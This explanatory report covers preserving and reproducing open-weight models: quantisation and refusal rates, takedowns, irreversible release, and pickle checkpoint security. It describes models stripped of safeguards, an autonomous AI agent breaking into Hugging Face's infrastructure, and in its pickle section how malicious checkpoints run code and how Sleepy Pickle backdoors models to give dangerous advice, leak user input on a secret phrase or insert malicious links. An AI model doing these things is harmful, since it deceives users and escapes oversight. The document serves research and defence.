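Some studies would be impossible on a hosted service even if it never changed. For *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention one of eight families of open-weight models. They identified 258 that needed access to the weights. They also examined 137 papers that used closed models. They sorted the work into eight uses.

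| Use | Does it need the weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: adapting a model to a task with further training | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination: studying a model's internal workings | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression: making a model smaller | Yes | 27% |
| Modification: other changes to a model | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining: broadening a model's general knowledge | Yes | 8% |
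| Combination: merging models or parts of them | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking: testing models on different chips | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting: sending inputs and studying the outputs | No | Left out of this sample |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used models in more than one way. Those two rows are marked "mostly" because some companies offer limited fine-tuning or examination of closed models. In practice, researchers who used closed models did almost nothing except prompt them.

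The percentages don't show how common research that uses weights is, because Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open model. They also did not test whether anyone could repeat the work. But their categories imply that most of these 258 studies can be repeated only by someone who has the same weights, and that access to a stable hosted version would not be enough.

### Is a 4-bit copy the same model?

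Many people who run an open-weight model use a quantised copy. A 4-bit copy typically rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space, so Llama 3.1 405B would need a little over 200 gigabytes of memory instead of 810. Because its weights differ from the original's, the copy fails the test of identical output. It is harder to establish whether the copy preserves the original's behaviour.

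Similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that a copy behaves like the original. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows this with simple arithmetic. If the original and the copy each answer 60% of questions correctly, the questions they both get right could make up anywhere from 20% (60 + 60 − 100) to 60% of the total. The paper proposes reporting this overlap, called correctness agreement. The researchers compressed four models with 3 to 8 billion weights to between 8 and 2 bits per weight, and found that individual answers usually changed even when overall accuracy held steady.

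Some of this shifting is noise. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, separated noise from real change by measuring how often three small chat models refused harmful requests. In one test, only 7% to 35% of the replies from 8-bit copies matched the original's token for token, but the rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. An 8-bit copy therefore seems to be a fair substitute for the original when measuring harmful replies.

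The 4-bit copies were less predictable. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of adversarial prompts at its original precision and 34.8% after 4-bit quantisation. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like attacks, so better recognition of harm does not fully explain the drop. Qwen2.5-3B moved towards harmful output in a different test, and Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

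Kaya then altered the weights by the same amount in random patterns. The effects averaged close to zero, which suggests that the specific pattern of rounding errors caused the shifts. A different 4-bit conversion, made with the program llama.cpp, produced neither shift. Kaya tested only models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

"The 4-bit version" of a model can therefore mean several files that behave differently. A researcher who used one should keep that exact file, because converting the original again with another tool may not give the same behaviour. A finding about the original may well hold for a 4-bit copy, but someone has to test it on that copy.

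Sometimes the 4-bit file is the original. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* page describes that Moonshot model as "native INT4", meaning that its developer built it to run with 4-bit weights, so a higher-precision copy would be the derivative. Reproducibility depends on which file the study used, and the number of bits alone doesn't identify that file.

### What retraining requires

A model's final weights contain no usable record of how to repeat its training. To retrain the model, an outsider needs the training data in its original order, the code and its settings, the random starting weights, and enough computing power. Most developers of open-weight models keep at least the data private. None of the eight model families in the CSET study had publicly available pretraining data.

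Two fully open families, Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, are exceptions. Pythia was built by EleutherAI to study how models change during training. EleutherAI trained 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on public data in the same order, and published 154 checkpoints for each.

Intermediate checkpoints are useful even to people who never retrain the model. A researcher can run the same test on each one to see when an ability appeared, which the final weights alone can't show, and then look at what data the model had been trained on by that point. Someone who retrains the model can use the checkpoints to find where the new run departs from the original. They can also start from a late checkpoint to save computing time, although continuing the original run exactly requires the training algorithm's internal state as well as the weights.

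Even with all of this material, a second training run will probably not produce identical weights. Training also has to calculate how to adjust each weight, and in that calculation the order of additions often does depend on which processing unit finishes first. One common way to avoid this in part of the calculation takes 40% more arithmetic, according to Thinking Machines Lab. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeatedly training the same image-recognition network with identical settings produced substantially different weights.

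Rounding differences can occasionally determine whether training works. In one experiment, Xin and colleagues trained a model on text it had generated itself. With ordinary software, the generating and training stages rounded differently and the run collapsed, while a run with matching arithmetic stayed stable. Someone with the full recipe for an OLMo model could probably train another with similar abilities, but should not expect to get the same weights.

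## How published weights disappear, and why they cannot be recalled

Because retraining can't recreate a model's exact weights, a published model lasts only as long as somebody keeps a copy. It is available if at least one person or organisation has the files and will share them. To use it, a researcher also needs a licence that permits the intended use and the hardware and software to run the model.

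A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A laboratory may lawfully hold a copy of Llama 3.1 405B but lack the hardware to load it. A generous licence doesn't help if everyone has deleted the files. Permission is also unclear for much of the hub. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) cites earlier research in which only 31% of models specified a licence. Someone can download an unlicensed model to preserve it, but can't be sure they have the right to republish it.

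### How models go missing

A published model can become harder to get in at least five ways.

| Event | Can a newcomer still get the files? | Effect on copies people already have |
|---|---|---|
| The owner deletes the page | Only from someone else's copy | None |
| The hub removes the page | Only from someone else's copy | None, unless the copy is on the same hub and breaks the same rule |
| The owner adds an access gate | Only by accepting conditions or getting approval | None |
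| The owner changes the licence | Yes, on the new terms | Usually none, if the old licence was irrevocable |
| The owner neglects the model | Yes, while the hub keeps the page | The files stay intact but become harder to run |

Owners sometimes delete models without warning. In July 2026, Microsoft took down its pages for Mage-Flow, a family of image models, according to *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, an unsigned news summary. The old links led to an error message, and users began sharing copies.

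Hubs also remove models that break their rules. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face took down a modified version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in early October 2026. The modified version's name advertised it for offensive hacking. Other modified models from the same uploader stayed up, including one that users could download only after accepting conditions.

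Some gated models are open to anyone who accepts the terms, while others require the owner to approve each request. If the owner stops answering requests, that can amount to removing the weights for new users.

The few available measurements suggest that losses are rare but uneven. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) rechecked 52,227 repositories at the end of its study and found that 95 of them, about 0.2%, were no longer accessible. Some of these may only have been renamed. The figure covers only the study period, so it is a poor guide to losses over ten years. It also counts an abandoned experiment the same as a model that hundreds of papers cite.

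Hundreds of model copies can disappear with a single account. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) studied models that people had modified to stop them refusing harmful requests. One account, Triangle104, had uploaded 936 compressed copies of such models. The account and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after the researchers collected their data in early 2026. 10a Labs does not report who removed them.

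This matters because much of the hub's content comes from small publishers. According to Hugging Face, models from individual users and from groups with no clear national base account for about half of all downloads. Few of them are likely to have planned what will happen to their models when they lose interest.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The best-known model to disappear is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. The company Runway published it on Hugging Face. Another company, Stability AI, had donated the computing power to train it, and immediately asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. In *Report: Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's page, julien-c flagged the dispute on Hugging Face's behalf and reserved the right to disable the page. Runway's chief executive denied any breach, and Stability AI withdrew the request.

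During the argument, a commenter quoted the model's licence, which grants everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to reproduce and distribute the model. The licence doesn't oblige anyone to host the model, but it gives people who copied it a good case for sharing their copies after the original is gone.

The original page disappeared in late August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that its writers, who work on AI safety, had been asking Hugging Face why it hosted the model. Researchers at Stanford had found hundreds of items of child sexual abuse material in a data set used to train it, and offenders were using the model to make more. When the writers found the page gone, they believed their questions had prompted the removal. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down and referred them to Runway, which did not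 reply, so the reason for the removal is still unknown.

The model had been the most popular image generator on the site, with more than 6 million downloads in the month before. It also remained on Civitai, a hub for image models, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai's spokesperson said the company would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse.

Other people also put the model back on Hugging Face. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is an archive page for people who need to test old models. Comfy-Org describes one file there as "hash-identical" to Runway's original. It converted the other to a 16-bit format, so that file's hash would not match the original's.

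The most-used copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 belongs to a volunteer account that lists one team member. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November 2025, which is still high for a three-year-old model that its publisher had withdrawn. These counts cover roughly the month before each date and include automated downloads, so the number of people who downloaded it is lower.

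The weights survived, but their original address stopped working. In aki0327's *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user mistook the error message for a problem with their licence agreement and asked Hugging Face to reset it. Another user explained that the page no longer existed and suggested the volunteer copy. In *stable-diffusion-v1.5*, the documentation for Xinference, a program for running models, still gives Runway's deleted page as the model's identifier. Any old research code that names that page will fail until someone edits it. SC Media reports that strangers can also re-register deleted account names and upload different files at the old address, which is less obvious than a failed download.

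Stable Diffusion 1.5 was unusually easy to preserve because millions of people had downloaded it, its licence clearly allowed redistribution, and it was only a few gigabytes. A model that a single laboratory published for one paper may have none of these advantages, and could disappear without anyone noticing until somebody tried to repeat the work.

### Dependence on one host

The archive and the volunteer copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are both on Hugging Face. They kept the model available when its owner left, but would not do so if Hugging Face closed or changed its rules. Hugging Face is also about to change owners.

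On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times the hub's annual revenue of $150 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). The hub runs on many companies' chips and clouds, and Stanciuc considers this neutrality a big reason for its popularity.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that the hub will stay open to models from every developer, keep supporting rival chips and cloud services, and not require users to have Nvidia hardware. He makes no promise about how long the hub will store old files or how much notice it would give before deleting them.

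Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not gone through. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a US Justice Department inquiry into whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. As of 4 December 2026, the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

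There is no sign that Nvidia plans to delete anything, and it has a commercial reason to keep models easy to find, because people need chips to run them. That reason is weaker for old and obscure checkpoints. Millions of rarely downloaded files cost money to store and lead to few chip sales, so any owner that wanted to cut costs might delete them first. This risk existed before the sale and would remain if regulators blocked the sale.

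Keeping weights on a single host also concentrates the risk of attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure in July 2026, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

### The cost of keeping a copy

Most laboratories that can afford to run a large model can easily afford to store it. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, one copy costs $2.80 a month, or about $34 a year, and three copies in different places cost about $100 a year. Downloading the model over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes a little over three hours.

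Saving intermediate checkpoints takes more storage than saving only the final weights. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights, so each of its 154 checkpoints takes 24 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the full set takes about 3.7 terabytes.

If the hub's roughly 3 million repositories averaged 10 gigabytes each, a full copy would take up 30 petabytes and cost about $7 million a year to store at the same price. The average is a guess, but an outside archive would almost certainly have to be selective. Choksi and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of models account for most downloads. Saving only those could cover most current use, but they are also the models that others are most likely to have saved already. Saving the obscure checkpoints that published papers rely on would probably do more for reproducibility.

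### Mirrors, torrents, archives and identifiers

The methods for keeping a model available protect against different kinds of loss.

| Method | Useful if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second copy on the same hub | The owner deletes the original | The hub can lose or remove both |
| Mirror on another hub | The first hub closes or removes the model | Depends on another company's rules and finances |
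| Torrent | Any one host fails | Works only while someone keeps sharing the whole file |
| Private copy | Every public copy disappears | Others can't check the work unless the holder shares it |
| University or public archive | Companies close or volunteers lose interest | Needs long-term funding and permission to redistribute |
| Citable identifier | Several versions exist and it is unclear which one a study used | Contains no weights |

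Torrents let people who have downloaded a file pass pieces of it to others, so in principle they need no central host. In practice, some model torrents still depend on one. *Torrenting Emerges as a Legal Decentralized Alternative for Downloading AI Models*, another unsigned summary, reports that llama.garden offers model torrents that use Hugging Face as a backup source. If Hugging Face failed, the torrents would keep working only for models that enough users had already downloaded in full. People tend to share popular files, so torrents are a poor way to preserve a checkpoint that is rarely downloaded.

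A university library or public archive is better suited to that job because it exists to keep things that few people want at any one time. Earlier proposals for a public archive of retired commercial models depended on companies handing over their weights, but an archive can download an open-weight model itself if the licence is suitable. It still has to pay for storage indefinitely and decide what to do about models that are legally risky or dangerous, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which could be both.

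Identifiers take less storage than archived weights but don't preserve them. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which studies how to remove training examples from a model, carefully documents its models. Its public records include the exact revision of each source model and the hashes of the final ones, but omit the weights because they are too large. If no copy survives, a reader can tell exactly which file is missing but can't get it. A paper that cites an identifier should therefore also state who has agreed to keep the weights.

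### The argument that release is irreversible

The copies that protect a model from accidental loss also prevent its developer from taking it back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

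1. After a developer publishes weights, copies spread beyond the original page.
2. The developer can't reach those copies.
3. Fixes that the developer makes later don't reach them either.
4. People therefore go on using flawed versions and misusing dangerous ones.
5. So a developer can't undo the release of a model that turns out to be harmful.

The evidence that copies spread is strong for models that people want. 10a Labs identified 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies of them, an average of 2.4 each. Most people who made copies had made none of the originals. They used formats suited to home computers, and some ran automated services that converted models on request. The number of copies per model varied widely, however. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, so many of the remaining originals must have had few copies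 or none.

These copies are also quantised, which matters to a scientist who needs the original weights but may not matter to someone who wants a model that answers dangerous questions.

Developers can't remove copies from private disks, and can remove only some of those on hubs. According to 10a Labs, removing one original leaves its mirrors in place. But three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, so a hub could remove about half of them at once by closing those accounts, as the disappearance of Triangle104 suggests. Other people could upload them again, and copies on other sites would remain.

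404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people, and that users uploaded some of them to Hugging Face under uninformative names. Going by the headline figure, at most about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared there. Some of the rest may be on other sites or in private collections. The takedown seems to have made most of these models harder for casual users to find, but it did not eliminate them.

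Removing a model from the most convenient places would probably reduce its use, particularly by people with little technical skill, because developers apparently choose what is convenient. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on models without safeguards. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, a program that fetches and runs a model with a single command, and only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

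The third premise also needs qualifying. A downloaded file doesn't update itself, and Choksi and colleagues observe that developers rarely update a model after releasing it. But software that requests a model by name usually gets the newest revision, such as the one that corrected Kimi K2's chat template. Fixes therefore reach people who want them and download the model again, but the people a safety fix is meant to stop can choose to keep the flawed version.

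### Whether old models stay in use

Most models attract little lasting attention. Choksi and colleagues collected data on 1,122,334 models that appeared on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 94,997, or 8.5%, had any comments or proposed changes, and discussion of most of those faded quickly. These figures measure discussion, not use, since a person can run a model for years without posting about it. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) similarly reports a significantly higher turnover rate on the hub than in older collections of software packages.

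Downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also declined. Between April and November 2025, they fell by 37% for the volunteer copy and by 86%, from 3.31 million to 476,000, for a companion model that fills in parts of an image. Part of the decline may be due to users switching to other copies. But the model was still being downloaded 2.36 million times a month more than a year after its original page disappeared, so a withdrawn model can stay in heavy use.

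Obsolescence reduces some risks more than others. The harm from a model's bad medical advice falls roughly in proportion to its number of users, and most people eventually move to a better model. Deliberate misuse may need only a few users. An image generator that could produce abuse material in 2022 can still do so, however many newer models exist. An old model's ability to find software flaws may become somewhat less useful as defenders improve, but only if they fix the flaws it can find.

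If a model has determined users, its developer can almost never be sure of removing every copy. Takedowns can still make the model less common and less convenient to use. They can also make it harder to study, because researchers usually look for a model at its official address and need to know that a replacement is authentic. An obscure model can disappear completely even though nobody wanted to suppress it.

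### The safety concern and the value to researchers

Irreversible release has already caused harm in some areas. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For language models, the most pressing concern now is hacking. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate set of tests with its safeguards removed, complied with every harmful request.

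Not everyone who downloads such a model intends harm. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications it found as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a popular tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it simply "turns a model into an answering machine". A determined criminal could use the tool at home, so removing already modified models from a hub would mainly affect people who lack the skill or patience to modify one themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, thinks that would make a meaningful difference.

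Researchers benefit from the same permanence. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Published weights also let outsiders keep studying a dangerous version after its developer has replaced it. OpenAI protected users when it rolled back the GPT-4o update, but outside researchers could no longer investigate why that version behaved as it did. If OpenAI had published the weights, researchers and anyone else could still run that version.

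The need to remove harmful models conflicts most directly with the need to preserve weights for research in the case of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The IEEE Spectrum article argues that even harmless use of the model victimises the children in its training data again, and that hubs should refuse to host it until someone rebuilds it without images of them. But a rebuilt model would have different weights, so researchers could not use it to check earlier studies. One possible compromise is an archive that keeps the original and gives access only to researchers with a specific need. This would slow some legitimate work and would not remove the copies already in circulation.

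Developers can't rely on recalling a model, so their main opportunity to prevent harm is before release. Casper and colleagues discuss giving limited access first, so that problems appear while the developer can still withdraw the model, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Several studies found that excluding such material substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but another found it ineffective for gpt-oss. If such a measure fails, a hosted service can add a filter, but anyone who runs published weights can switch a filter off.

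### Whether developers will keep releasing weights

Weights that are already public will remain useful for research, but they will become less and less representative of current AI if developers stop publishing new ones. *Open Weight Durability*, an essay from September 2026, argues that developers could stop. Large models are expensive to train, and the essay says open releases almost certainly don't pay for themselves. It attributes these releases to temporary conditions, including heavy investment in AI, the prestige of openness and the lead OpenAI and Anthropic have over their competitors.

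A company that is behind gives up little by publishing its model and may gain users and attention, while a company in the lead would be giving away its main product. The essay cites Meta, which promoted open weights when it was behind and held back when it seemed to be ahead, and predicts that a Chinese laboratory that overtook the leading American models would also stop publishing. Companies that published their models once also gained from outside programmers who built tools for them, but most open models now work with the same tools, so a company can get this benefit without publishing its own.

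Chip makers have a more durable reason to release open models, because every organisation that runs its own model needs hardware. Nvidia says it has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, another essay, suggests that Nvidia also gains if AI development is spread among many companies, none of them strong enough to design its own chips. If these essays are right, researchers can expect Nvidia and developers that are trying to catch up to keep releasing open models, but may not get the weights of the very best ones.

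Governments could also restrict the release of model weights. Nvidia added this to the risks it disclosed to investors when it announced its purchase of Hugging Face, according to *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the company's filing. Such a rule could also force a hub to remove models it already hosts, and researchers who relied on the hub's copies would then need to find others.

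## How loading a pickle file runs code

Many older checkpoints survive only as pickle files, a format from Python, the language of most machine-learning software. Loading a pickle file runs the program inside it with the full permissions of whoever loads it.

### Why Python saves objects as instructions

JSON, a common text format, stores numbers, text, lists and tables of named values, and software can read it without running any code from the file. But JSON can't represent everything in a running program. According to the official documentation for Python's *pickle* module, JSON can't save custom classes (types of object that a programmer has defined) by default, and it can't record that two objects share the same piece of memory.

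Both gaps matter for models. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) gives an example with two tensors, one holding the numbers 1 to 9 and the other giving access to only the even ones. They share one block of memory, so doubling the even numbers also changes the first tensor. The tensors still share memory after someone saves both and loads them again. A format that wrote out two separate lists of values would lose this sharing.

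Pickle preserves the structure of Python objects by saving a recipe for rebuilding them, such as "create an object of this class, fill in these attributes, and put the same object in both places". The recipe refers to classes and functions by name and doesn't include their code, so the machine that loads the file must already have that code. Python's developers designed it this way so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved by an earlier version.

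Machine-learning researchers had practical reasons to adopt pickle. As the security company Trail of Bits points out in *Never a dill moment* (2021), pickle needs no extra software, handles custom objects, and lets people pause training and resume it later. PyTorch's Lua-based predecessor had a format that its developers wrote from scratch. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Is new serialization format documented?*, PyTorch relied on pickle because it was robust and followed Python's conventions, although this gave the developers less control. Pickle then became the default format for PyTorch weights and is still common on hubs.

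### The pickle machine

Python loads these files with a component called the pickle machine, which reads the file from beginning to end and carries out one instruction, or opcode, at a time. It keeps objects on a stack, where opcodes add, remove or combine items at the top. A second area, the memo, stores objects that will be used again, which lets the machine restore shared objects. The last opcode, STOP, ends loading and returns the object on top of the stack to the user's program.

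Most opcodes only create or arrange data. Trail of Bits traced a file that stores a short list containing a number, a piece of text and a small table. The file's 15 opcodes put values on the stack and assemble them, and none calls an outside function.

A few opcodes in pickle's virtual machine fetch a Python function and call it, and that function can do anything Python can do. This makes the machine dangerous even though it has no loops, conditions or arithmetic of its own.

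### A file that prints a message

The table traces a handmade file that calls Python's `print` function to display text on the screen and then builds a "model" with a single weight. The top of the stack is on the right.

| Step | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLOBAL | Imports the function `print` | `print` |
| 2 | MARK | Adds a marker | `print`, marker |
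| 3 | UNICODE | Adds the text "Hello" | `print`, marker, "Hello" |
| 4 | TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into a group of arguments | `print`, ("Hello",) |
| 5 | REDUCE | Calls `print` with those arguments, so "Hello" appears on the screen | None (Python's value for "no result") |
| 6 | POP | Discards the top item | empty |
| 7 | EMPTY_DICT | Adds an empty table of names and values | {} |
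| 8 | UNICODE | Adds the text "bias" | {}, "bias" |
| 9 | FLOAT | Adds the number 0.5 | {}, "bias", 0.5 |
| 10 | SETITEM | Stores the number in the table under that name | {"bias": 0.5} |
| 11 | STOP | Hands the table to the user's program | empty |

The message appears at step 5, before the machine has started to build the model. The user's program receives the model only at step 11. Inspecting the model then can't prevent the call, and it wouldn't reveal the call either, because the table contains only one ordinary weight. The call happens even if the user never runs the model.

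Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a similar test, which adds a `print` call to a pickle file that holds one sentence. Loading the file prints the added message and then returns the sentence intact.

Even a damaged pickle file can run code. A researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* explains that Python executes opcodes as it reads them, without first checking that the whole file is valid. If the example file broke off after step 5, the user would see "Hello" and then an error instead of a model.

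A user can inspect a pickle file without running it with Python's `pickletools` module, which lists the file's opcodes.

### What `__reduce__` is for

The REDUCE opcode takes its name from `__reduce__`, a method that a class's author can write to specify how to rebuild objects of that class. When Python saves such an object, it calls `__reduce__`, which usually returns a function and the arguments to give it. Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. When someone loads the file, Python runs

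function(*arguments)

and uses the result as the rebuilt object. The notation, from van Rossum and Peters (2003), in *PEP 307*, a design document for Python, means "call the function with these arguments". `__reduce__` can also return further items, such as saved attributes that Python should restore after the call.

Python needs the `__reduce__` method because it can't rebuild every object just by copying its attributes. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example of a tensor class whose numbers are in a separate file. The class's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file, with the file's name as the argument. The pickle then contains a short instruction to call that function in place of the numbers themselves, and loading it produces a working tensor. Real tensors need similar handling because compiled code manages the memory that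 holds their numbers, and pickle's generic code can't reconstruct that memory by itself.

Python doesn't check whether the function named in a pickle file has anything to do with rebuilding an object, so the file's maker can name any function on the user's machine, including ones that pass commands to the operating system. Python also has built-in functions that run a piece of text as a program. A pickle file can't contain functions of its own, but this restriction gives no protection, because the file can contain a program as text and have one of these built-in functions run it.

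### Import, invoke and alter

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the security-sensitive operations in pickle files into three groups. The table gives one ordinary use of each in a PyTorch checkpoint.

| Operation | Typical opcodes | Benign use | Hostile use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import: fetch a class or function by name | GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL | Fetch the class of ordered table that PyTorch uses to hold named weights | Fetch a function that runs system commands |
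| Invoke: call a function or create an object | REDUCE, NEWOBJ | Call PyTorch's function for rebuilding a tensor | Call the system function with arguments the attacker chose |
| Alter: change an object that already exists | SETITEMS, APPENDS | Add each tensor to the table under its name | Change an object outside the model that other software relies on |

The most familiar attack combines an import with a call, as steps 1 and 5 do in the `print` example. An import alone can also be harmful, because Python runs a module's code when it first imports the module. This is less useful to an attacker because it works only if the victim's machine has a module that does something harmful on import.

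Altering an object is harmless if the file has just created it, like the table in step 10. But a file can also import and alter an object that Python or another library is already using. The effect may then appear later, when other software uses that object.

The BUILD opcode restores an object's saved state by calling the object's own restoring method, or by updating its attributes directly if it has no such method. In an example from Python's documentation, an object is pickled partway through reading a text file, and its restoring method reopens the file and moves forward to the line it had reached.

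A harmless checkpoint uses the same opcodes as a malicious one. They differ in which functions they call, what arguments they pass and which objects they change.

### Inside a PyTorch checkpoint

Since version 1.6.0, PyTorch has by default saved a checkpoint as an uncompressed ZIP archive of several files, one of which is the pickle program.

| Entry in the archive | Contents |
|---|---|
| `data.pkl` | The pickle program, with the names and shapes of the tensors and the instructions for assembling them |
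| `data/0`, `data/1` and so on | The numbers themselves, with one entry for each block of memory |
| `byteorder` | The order in which the saving computer arranged the bytes of each number |
| `version` | A version number that the loader can use |

An ordinary load of a weights file, with no restrictions on what it can call, works roughly as follows:

1. PyTorch opens the archive and starts the pickle machine on `data.pkl`.
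2. The machine imports PyTorch's function for rebuilding tensors.
3. An opcode reads a "persistent ID", which is pickle's way of referring to something outside the pickle. PyTorch uses it to find the right block of numbers, such as `data/0`.
4. Further opcodes add the tensor's shape and its position within the block.
5. REDUCE calls the function, which returns the finished tensor.
6. The machine adds the tensor to the table of weights under a name such as `l0.weight`.

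PyTorch copies the bytes in the `data/` entries into memory as numbers and doesn't pass them to the pickle machine. Someone who changes these bytes can change how the model behaves, but can't run code this way unless the loader has a bug.

The pickle part is tiny compared with the numbers. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each has 14 gigabytes of numbers. Assuming it has 300 tensors and each needs about 200 bytes of instructions, `data.pkl` takes up about 60 kilobytes, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the total. An attacker can add a short sequence of opcodes to `data.pkl` without changing any of the numbers. The model would still load and give its usual answers, and the file would be almost exactly the same size.

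PyTorch normally stores a checksum for each entry, which can reveal accidental damage. The checksum does not protect against tampering, because anyone who changes an entry can calculate a new one.

Older versions of PyTorch used a different layout, and current versions put the numbers from certain specialised chips inside the pickle itself. If a developer saves a whole model instead of just its weights, `data.pkl` refers to the model's own classes and usually needs more imports. PyTorch recommends saving only the weights, for compatibility.

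### What an attacker gains

Code in a pickle file runs as part of the user's own program. It can normally read and change any file the user can, including saved passwords and access keys for cloud services, and it can connect to the internet. In 2021, Trail of Bits demonstrated this by altering a model from PyTorch's official tutorial so that loading it listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

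Companies that run models for their customers face the same risk. If a cloud service doesn't separate its customers properly, code in one customer's malicious checkpoint could reach another's models and data.

But the attacker doesn't know what kind of machine the code will run on. Trail of Bits notes in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* that isolated environments, limited permissions and controls on outgoing traffic can prevent serious damage. The company therefore looked at a different target, the model the victim is loading, which the hostile code can reach on any machine where the load succeeds.

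Trail of Bits published this technique in 2024 under the name Sleepy Pickle. The added code runs during loading and changes the model in memory before the user's program receives it. It can change some of the weights, or it can replace the functions that handle the model's input and output. The company gave three demonstrations:

- It changed a small share of the weights in GPT-2-XL, an early language model from OpenAI, so that the model gave dangerous medical advice but kept its other knowledge. The change made the pickle file less than 0.1% larger.
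- It made a model record what users typed and reveal it later to someone who knew a secret phrase.
- It made a model that summarises web pages add malicious links to its summaries.

Isolating the machine from the internet would not stop the first of these attacks, because the harm comes through the model's normal answers.

Adding instructions to a checkpoint changes its hash, so a user who knows the original's hash can tell that someone has modified the file. Trail of Bits says that a static comparison can't detect the change to the model and that the attack leaves no trace on the disk, but this is true only of the altered model, which exists in memory, and not of the file that delivered the attack. The hash check fails if the only hash available is the hostile version's. It can also fail if the code arrives in a different pickle file, because Trail of Bits found that one pickle can corrupt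 a model from another file when a program loads both.

A correct hash for the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that the program ran the model those weights define. A study could record the right file but describe the behaviour of an altered model, and someone who later examined the stored weights would find nothing to explain the results. Two laboratories could also get different models from the same file, since the code in the medical demonstration changed the model or left it alone depending on the computer's time zone.

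### Why Python's developers have not fixed it

Python's documentation gives no reason to expect that a future version will close this hole. It opens with the warning "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust", and presents the ability to run code as a consequence of how the format works.

More than twenty years ago, *3.14.6 Security*, a section of the manual for Python 2.2, advised programmers never to load a pickle of doubtful origin. That version had a safety check that refused to call certain functions unless a programmer had marked them as safe. In *new features for 2.3?*, a January 2003 message to other developers, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, wrote that he wanted to remove the check and that he had not designed pickle "with safety in mind". He thought that some holes might be accidental and that better checking could close those, but that others might be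 impossible to close without redesigning the format.

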